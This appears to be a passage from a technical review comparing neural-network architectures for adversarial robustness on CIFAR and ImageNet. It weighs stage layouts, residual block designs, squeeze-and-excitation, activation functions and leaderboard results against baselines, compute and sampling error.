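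Peng and colleagues describe this as a consistent gain of 1 to 3 points, but only seven of the 13 results are in that range, with four smaller and two larger. They give one figure per network on CIFAR-10, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The 0.31-point gain for WRN-28-10 with TRADES is about the same as the standard deviation of 0.29 that Shihua Huang and colleagues measured for that network and training method.

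With standard adversarial training, WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3.51 points while its clean accuracy rose by only 0.08, so its large gains do not come from better classification of clean images. The Ra networks differ in this from WRN-34-R, whose higher clean accuracy could account for up to half of its gain.

The new architecture helps WRN-22-10 and WRN-28-10 much less when the training loss is better, although it helps ResNet-50 more with TRADES and MART than with standard adversarial training. Switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES raises the ordinary WRN-28-10 from 48.45% to 51.79% under AutoAttack, but raises its Ra version only from 51.96% to 52.10%. TRADES cannot fully explain the small gain from the architecture, because Wang and colleagues' recipe also uses it. The deeper network may need more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to improve on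 what TRADES already achieves.

### Baselines and computation

The gains with generated images depend partly on weak baselines. Peng and colleagues retrained the ordinary WRN-28-10 and got 61.66% under AutoAttack, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 63.35% with the same batch size and number of epochs (standard deviation 0.12 over five trainings). The Ra network's gain falls from 3.45 to 1.76 points when measured against the published figure. For WRN-70-16, the published score is 65.54% and the retrained score is 65.02%, so the gain falls from 1.31 to 0.79 points.

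Wang and colleagues' networks already used SiLU, so the new activation function cannot explain any gain over their published scores. If the retrained baselines used ReLU, which is Peng and colleagues' default, that could account for some of their shortfall. Differences between laboratories may also contribute. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 63.03% for WRN-28-10 with TRADES and 20 million generated images, also below Wang and colleagues' 64.27% with the same number of images. Such differences may lower the scores of Ra networks too, so the comparison with published figures could understate the gain. A reasonable range for the gain on WRN-28-10 is 1.76 to 3.45 points.

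The Ra networks also use more computation than the networks they match in parameters. A full block takes the same computation in every stage, so multiplying the number of blocks by the square of the width factor gives a rough estimate of relative FLOPs. This gives 15 × 12² = 2,160 for WRN-34-12 and 43 × 9² = 3,483 for its Ra version, or 1.6 times as much. By the same estimate, the Ra version of WRN-28-10 uses 1.8 times as much computation as the original, and that of WRN-70-16 uses 1.5 times as much. The estimate assumes the usual resolution in each stage and ignores the stem and squeeze-and-excitation.

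The extra computation that the Ra design adds to WRN-28-10 would be enough to run an ordinary WRN-34-12 instead. With standard adversarial training, Peng and colleagues' ordinary WRN-34-12 beats their ordinary WRN-28-10 by 0.90 points under AutoAttack, about a quarter of the Ra network's gain. With generated images, the difference is 1.17 points, about a third of the gain. With TRADES, Shihua Huang and colleagues found a difference of 0.31 points between the two ordinary networks, as much as the Ra design gained. At equal compute, the Ra design therefore shows no sign of an advantage with TRADES, but it keeps a substantial one in the other two cases.

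### Two ways to shrink the last stage

Hanxun Huang and colleagues' WRN-34-R and Peng and colleagues' Ra networks both give the last stage a smaller share of the network. WRN-34-R widens the earlier stages, while the Ra networks have many more blocks in those stages and fewer channels throughout.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Width factors | WD ratio | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 5, 5, 5 | 12, 12, 12 | 57.6 | 9.6 billion |
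| WRN-34-R | 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 96 | 19.1 billion |
| Ra WRN-34-12 | 18, 20, 5 | 9, 9, 9 | 11.2 | about 16 billion (estimate) |
| WRN-A1 | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | 10.9 | about 5 billion |

WRN-34-R is more robust than WRN-34-12 even though its WD ratio is much further from the recommended range. The ratio alone therefore isn't enough to rank networks, partly because it leaves out the stage that WRN-34-R narrows. Still, the deeper design seems a better use of computation. With standard adversarial training, Peng and colleagues report that Ra WRN-34-12 beats WRN-34-R by 1.75 points under AutoAttack, and by the estimate above it needs fewer FLOPs. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 86.50% against 87.85%. They took WRN-34-R's scores from the original paper instead of retraining it, so differences in training could affect the comparison.

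The 7:3 rule, which Shihua Huang and colleagues derived from three-stage networks on CIFAR-10, supports the range of WD ratios that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet. The four shapes that Huang and colleagues recommend, of which WRN-A1 is the smallest, have WD ratios between 10.9 and 11.8, all within that range.

### A different residual block

Shihua Huang and colleagues also redesigned the block. They compared several designs on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, keeping computation at about 39 billion FLOPs. Every design places the activation function before each convolution instead of after it, which considerably helped the basic two-convolution block. The networks in the table have 11 blocks per stage and a width factor of 16, and each row from the third onwards adds one change to the row above.

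| Block | PGD-20 | CW-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| Convolution split into parallel groups | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| Groups also connected in a chain | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| Modified squeeze-and-excitation | 60.48% | 57.78% |

The largest gain, almost two points under PGD-20, comes from chaining the groups of channels so that each group also receives the output of the one before it. In smaller networks, however, the plain basic block was more robust than the plain bottleneck block.

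Shihua Huang and colleagues combined the new block with the 7:3 rule to produce RobustResNet-A1. Trained with TRADES, it reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.76 points above WRN-28-10, with about the same FLOPs and roughly half the parameters. Peng and colleagues' Ra WRN-28-10 reached 52.10% with the same loss and an estimated 1.8 times the FLOPs. The two groups' scores for the ordinary WRN-28-10 differ by only 0.13 points, so the comparison is fairly safe. RobustResNet-A1 is the better choice for training with TRADES without extra data.

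### Does squeeze-and-excitation help?

The block in that design contains a modified form of squeeze-and-excitation because the ordinary form made networks less robust. With a reduction ratio of 16, the ordinary form lowered the large bottleneck network's accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.62 points, from 57.49% to 56.87%. Accuracy still fell by 0.39 points when it was placed directly after the three-by-three convolution, as Peng and colleagues do. Shihua Huang and colleagues suspect that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. Their version adds the original channels back after the reweighting. This multiplies each channel by a number between 1 and 2, so the network cannot switch any channel off. At the same ratio, this version raised accuracy by 0.37 points.

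Peng and colleagues blame the reduction ratio instead. They trained WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and six different ratios.

| Reduction ratio | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change under AutoAttack (points) | Change under PGD-20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.13 | +0.76 | +0.84 |
| 4 | +2.93 | +0.75 | +0.88 |
| 8 | +2.66 | +0.73 | +0.75 |
| 16 | +1.15 | +0.51 | +0.40 |
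| 32 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 64 | −0.92 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

High ratios reduce robustness in this experiment, but the two groups still disagree about a ratio of 16. Peng and colleagues find a gain of 0.51 points under AutoAttack and 0.40 under PGD-20, while Shihua Huang and colleagues find a loss of 0.62 points under PGD-20. One network has about ten times as many parameters as the other, the blocks are of different types, and one group used TRADES while the other used standard adversarial training. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and so could chance, since the gains and losses are all small. Training one network with both losses at ratios of 4 and 16 would narrow down the cause.

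The gain that Peng and colleagues found also appears to come entirely from higher clean accuracy. The share of WRN-22-10's correct classifications that survived AutoAttack fell slightly, from 57.7% without squeeze-and-excitation to 56.6% with it at a ratio of 4.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the modified version is unnecessary, but their experiments do not include it. In Shihua Huang and colleagues' tests, the modified version improved robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ratios of 16, 32 and 64, including the two ratios at which the ordinary version hurt WRN-22-10.

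### When do smooth activation functions help?

The disagreement over SiLU has more to do with how the network is trained. One relevant setting is weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. Most of these networks also use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel and then applies a learned scale and shift. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions such as SiLU work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift.

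Even with that correction, and with weight decay tuned separately for each function, ReLU did at least as well as the smooth functions in most of their tests with a 100-epoch TRADES recipe. These tests covered three datasets and several network sizes. SiLU did better than ReLU on CIFAR-10 when they trained for 400 epochs with larger batches and weight averaging.

Peng and colleagues reply that exempting the scale and shift from weight decay is the correct implementation. This answers only part of the objection, because ReLU remained competitive after the exemption. On ImageNet, they gained 3.48 points from SiLU alone, which shows that a smooth function can help outside the long recipe. But in their main CIFAR-10 comparisons they apply all the changes together, so those comparisons don't isolate SiLU's contribution.

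Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that what matters is how sharply the function bends. They tested several adjustable functions, including

$$\sigma_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

which is SiLU when $\alpha=1$ and approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, peaks at $\alpha/2$. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this peak was between 4 and 10. The pattern held for three training methods, for ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, and on both CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100.

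Ordinary SiLU, which has a peak of only 0.5, reached 48.08% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and DAJAT, a training method based on data augmentation. ReLU reached 51.37%, and GELU, another smooth function, reached 51.69%. The adjustable function with a peak of 7 reached 54.79%. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, but the gaps of about three points are much larger than the usual variation between runs.

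They explain the optimum through the loss surface, which shows how the loss changes with the weights. A sharply bending activation function can make this surface more curved, and networks in sharply curved regions tend to do worse on new images. A function that bends too little is nearly linear, which limits what the network can learn. They found that the surface was flattest when the peak was between 4 and 10, but they measured this on networks trained non-adversarially.

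The peak does not explain every difference between functions. ELU has a higher peak than SiLU or GELU, at 1.0, but reached only 43.11%. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues also tried a form of SiLU with a learnable parameter, which scored 33.76% under PGD-10 at 4/255, slightly below ordinary SiLU's 34.07%.

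## How well do the gains hold on other data, networks and training methods?

Both designs improved robustness under AutoAttack in every setting tested in their papers, but by very different amounts. Narrowing the last stage added 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and less than one point on other types of network. Peng and colleagues' principles added six to nine points on ImageNet, the dataset they used to choose the principles, and an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. With 50 million generated training images, the principles' gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.38 points, which could be chance.

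### A narrower last stage outside CIFAR-10

Hanxun Huang and colleagues also compared WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and on which accuracies are much lower. On CIFAR-10, they trained three other kinds of network with the last stage cut to 40% of its channels: VGG-11, a plain chain of convolutions without residual connections; DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its stage; and a network found by DARTS, an automatic search method. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint for CIFAR-100 and for two of these three networks, with gains in percentage points.

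| Ordinary network and dataset | Training method | Ordinary | Narrower last stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12, CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 24.42% | 25.20% | 0.78 |
| WRN-34-12, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.85% | 25.23% | 0.38 |
| WRN-34-12, CIFAR-100 | MART | 26.92% | 28.63% | 1.71 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 39.84% | 40.65% | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 50.34% | 50.54% | 0.20 |

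All five comparisons show a gain, but each comes from a single pair of networks, and the two smallest gains are no larger than the usual variation between training runs. TRADES produced the largest gain on CIFAR-10 and the smallest on CIFAR-100, so no training method consistently favours the new layout. The altered VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 have 37% and 14% fewer parameters than the originals, because the group did not widen them again afterwards, so the rule is useful for these two networks even if the true gain in robustness is zero.

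The table omits the DARTS network because its scores are unreliable. The altered DARTS network and the altered DenseNet-121 have identical accuracies under AutoAttack at both checkpoints, 47.75% and 50.54%, although their scores under PGD-20 differ. Under a third attack, CW, the two altered networks also have identical scores, and so do the two original networks. Someone probably copied figures from one row to the other, and the error is in both the preprint and the conference version. This also puts DenseNet-121's gain of 0.20 points in doubt. Under GAMA, a 100-step attack for which the two networks' scores differ, DenseNet-121 gains 0.44 points and the DARTS network gains 0.20.

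On ImageNet, Hanxun Huang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of ResNet-50 to 40% of its width, then widened the whole network to restore its original parameter count. With Fast-AT training, this raised accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.48% to 31.14%. Clean accuracy rose from 55.45% to 56.63%, and the share of correct classifications that survived the attack stayed at 55.0%, so nearly all of the 0.66-point gain came from classifying clean images better. They did not test the network with AutoAttack. Starting from the same network and using the same training method and attack, Peng and colleagues gained 3.28 points with a deeper and narrower shape.

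### The design principles on CIFAR-100

Peng and colleagues chose their principles by testing networks on ImageNet's validation images, and they report their final ImageNet results on the same images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are therefore a better test of whether the principles transfer.

On CIFAR-100, the Ra network is more accurate under AutoAttack in all 13 comparisons, by 0.21 to 2.98 points. The gains are again smallest for WRN-28-10 with the better losses, at 0.21 points with TRADES and 0.33 with MART. They were only 0.31 and 0.51 points on CIFAR-10, so the smaller benefit with these losses is probably real. The largest gain, 2.98 points, is for WRN-28-10 with a million generated images.

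Ra WRN-34-12 led WRN-34-R by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, but on CIFAR-100 the two are nearly equal under AutoAttack, at 25.18% and 25.20%. WRN-34-R also has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 61.33% against 59.46%. Two groups trained these networks separately, and their CIFAR-100 scores for the ordinary WRN-34-12 differ by 0.73 points, so small differences between the designs mean little.

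### The larger gains on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Peng and colleagues trained three pairs of networks with standard adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Ordinary network | Parameters, ordinary and Ra | Ordinary | Ra | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 and 26 million | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 | 6.30 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 and 46 million | 39.78% | 46.26% | 6.48 | 4.82 |
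| WRN-101-2 | 127 and 104 million | 42.00% | 48.94% | 6.94 | 4.14 |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance or selection. Higher clean accuracy accounts for around two fifths of each gain, if the share of correct classifications that survive the attack is held at the ordinary network's level. The stem probably explains part of the difference from CIFAR, since a wide residual network on CIFAR works at full resolution from the start and has no early downsampling to postpone.

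The ordinary networks also use an old design, and newer ones already contain some of the same changes. Peng and colleagues took both the postponed downsampling and the placement of squeeze-and-excitation from RegNet, a family of networks designed for clean accuracy. Among the existing networks they trained with Fast-AT, RegNetY-8GF reached 40.15% under PGD-10 at 4/255, compared with 33.90% for ResNet-101 and 42.06% for its Ra version. RegNetY-8GF therefore achieved about three quarters of the Ra version's improvement over ResNet-101, with fewer parameters (39 million) than either.

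The small, medium and large networks in *RobArch* are almost certainly the same trained models as the three Ra networks, under different names. They match in parameter count, and their clean and AutoAttack accuracies are the same to the second decimal. *RobArch* therefore doesn't independently confirm the ImageNet results.

If the ImageNet networks follow the *RobArch* design, they contain two changes that are not among the three principles. *RobArch* splits each three-by-three convolution into two parallel groups of channels and removes the first normalisation layer of each block. These changes raised accuracy under the PGD-10 attack by only 0.61 and 0.40 points, so they explain little of the gain.

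The grouping does, however, affect the WD ratio. The large RobArch network has 7, 11 and 18 blocks in its first three stages, and its listed widths imply 128, 256 and 504 channels in their three-by-three convolutions. Its WD ratio is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{128}{7}+\tfrac{256}{11}+\tfrac{504}{18}\right)\approx 23.2,$$

well outside the recommended range of 7.5 to 13.5. Counting only the channels in one group halves the ratio to 11.6, which is inside the range. The most robust ImageNet network therefore supports the range only under this second way of measuring width, which would make the range an uncertain guide for networks without groups.

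### The model trained on 50 million generated images

Peng and colleagues also trained Ra WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images, using the recipe of Wang and colleagues. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the ordinary WRN-70-16, a gap of 0.38 points. Under PGD-20 the gap was 1.39 points.

The difference of 0.38 points amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images. If those images are a random sample of the images the network might meet, the standard error of one score is

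$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7107\times 0.2893}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0045,$$

or 0.45 points, already more than the difference. For two networks tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.64 points. But both networks saw the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both, which makes a paired comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the Ra network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the ordinary network does. The standard error of the difference is then about

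$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{10{,}000}.$$

If the networks disagree on 500 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 points, and the lead of 0.38 points falls short of the usual 95% threshold. The lead would pass if they disagreed on fewer than about 375 images. The published accuracies give only the difference $b-c=38$, so checking this requires each network's result on every image. Even then, the test would compare only these two trained networks. Comparing the architectures would require training each one several times to rule out a lucky initialization.

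The gain from the architecture also shrinks as the training improves. For WRN-70-16, it is 1.94 points with standard adversarial training, 1.31 points with one million generated images (0.79 against the published baseline) and 0.38 points with 50 million. Going from one million to 50 million images improves the ordinary network by 5.67 points, about fifteen times the 0.38 points that the new architecture adds with 50 million images.

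### Architecture against data and compute

Ra WRN-70-16 no longer leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, where it ranked fourth in April 2026. The two ordinary wide residual networks above it come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). The last column of the table is calculated from the number of blocks and their widths.

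| Rank | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Operations per image, WRN-70-16 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.4 |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 0.3 |
| 4 | Ra WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | about 1.5 |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1 |

WRN-94-16 beats the Ra network by 2.64 points with slightly less computation per image. Its lead therefore comes mainly from its training, which used six times as many generated images. WRN-82-8 needs only about a fifth of the Ra network's computation per image and has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. It scores 0.52 points higher than the Ra network, but that difference is within sampling error.

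However, WRN-82-8, the efficient network on the leaderboard, is also deep and narrow, so it does not show that shape is unimportant. It has 13 blocks per stage and is half as wide as WRN-70-16. Its WD ratio is 14.8, just above Peng and colleagues' range, while that of WRN-70-16 is 34.9. WRN-82-8 has an ordinary last stage, stem and block. Training it and a Ra network of equal compute on the same 300 million images would show how much the Ra network's other changes still add.

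WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operator added after training, ranks second. MeanSparse raised the network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operator lowered it to 73.10%, below the original network's score. On Ra WRN-70-16, the operator raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. Gains of one or two points under AutoAttack can therefore disappear under an adapted attack when a defence adds components that interfere with gradients. Neither the stage layout nor the Ra block is known to have this problem.

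WRN-34-R ranks 24th with weight averaging and 25th without it. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list had no entry from either study. An ordinary WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images led that list at 42.66%. Peng and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 network reached 38.73% with one million images, which would have placed sixth. They lacked the computing resources to train on 50 million.

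### Transformers and pretrained networks

Peng and colleagues report that their networks are more robust than transformers of similar size. On ImageNet, the three Ra networks beat the corresponding XCiT transformers by 2.36, 1.02 and 1.34 points under AutoAttack, although XCiT has higher clean accuracy at each size. On CIFAR-10, Ra WRN-34-12 trained with one million generated images reaches 65.71%, against 57.58% for the largest XCiT. The ordinary WRN-34-12 reaches 62.83% with the same images, so the Ra design accounts for only 2.88 points of the 8.13-point lead.

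The transformer scores come from other papers that used other training recipes, and the recipe can matter more than the architecture. Peng and colleagues used Fast-AT on ImageNet to train ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers. It reached only 10.51% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, compared with 30.43% for ResNet-50. With a recipe suited to it, ConvNeXt-T reaches 41.60% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, and beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 6.64 points.

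The results change again with pretrained networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 of them, with 5 to 90 million parameters. It fine-tunes each one on six small datasets with two losses and three fine-tuning methods, for a total of 1,440 combinations. It trains against adversarial changes of up to 4/255 and tests on clean images, three kinds of adversarial change, and common distortions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets. The best overall was ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on a large labelled version of ImageNet and fine-tuned with TRADES, followed by two hybrids of convolution and attention.

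ConvNeXt cuts images into separate patches and uses one activation function per block instead of three. Peng and colleagues found both choices worse than the alternatives when they trained ResNet-50 from scratch. ConvNeXt still came first when it started from pretrained weights, despite breaking these two design rules. Its success doesn't prove that the two choices are good, because it differs from its rivals in many other ways. The evidence for large convolutional networks is also limited, since ConvNeXt-B was the only purely convolutional architecture among the large ones.

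### Separating the network from its training

A gain attributed to architecture can also come from the way the network reaches its final shape. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, start with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks have a quarter of their usual internal channels, and add channels during adversarial training. At each step they enlarge the block with the highest score

$$u_l=\frac{r_l}{d_l},\qquad r_l=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_{l,i}\log p_{l,i}\Big).$$

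Here $d_l$ is the number of internal channels in block $l$, and $p_{l,i}$ are the singular values of the block's outputs on attacked images, scaled to add up to 1. The effective rank $r_l$ estimates how many independent directions those outputs use. A high score means a block produces varied outputs from few channels, so it is a candidate for more channels. The comparison on CIFAR-10 keeps FLOPs within 1% of those of an ordinary ResNet-18.

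| Method | Parameters, ResNet-18 = 1 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilised loss only | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilised loss, growth in fixed order | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Stabilised loss, guided growth (GRAPE) | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

The full method gains 5.24 points, but 4.35 come from the stabilised loss, which smooths the loss surface around vulnerable images and leaves the architecture unchanged. Growing the blocks in a fixed order, which ends with an ordinary ResNet-18, adds 0.47 points, and choosing where to grow adds another 0.42. Both of these smaller gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, and Ye and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. Guided growth without the stabilised loss gains a more convincing 1.58 points.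 None of the five methods trains the final uneven network from scratch, so that gain could come from the network's shape or from the process of growing it.

*NERO-Net* searches for robust networks without adversarial training. Its evolutionary algorithm trains each candidate on ordinary images and scores it on both clean accuracy and resistance to FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Its designers acknowledge that FGSM may overestimate robustness, but they chose it because a stronger attack would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving no basis for selection. After longer ordinary training, the best network reached 93% on clean images and 47% under FGSM. With adversarial training, it reached about 40% under AutoAttack, roughly ten points below an ordinary WRN-34-12 with standard adversarial training. A design that resists a weak attack without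 adversarial training may therefore not be a good starting point for adversarial training.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared how training and architecture affect the decision boundary itself, rather than accuracy under attack. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on, and measured how sharply the boundary curves at these points. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, and the training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. This fits the accuracy figures, in which adversarial training adds about 50 points and a new layout only a few. However, the main comparison covers only two residual networks and does not vary the size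 of individual stages, so it can't rule out effects as small as those Hanxun Huang's and Peng's groups report.
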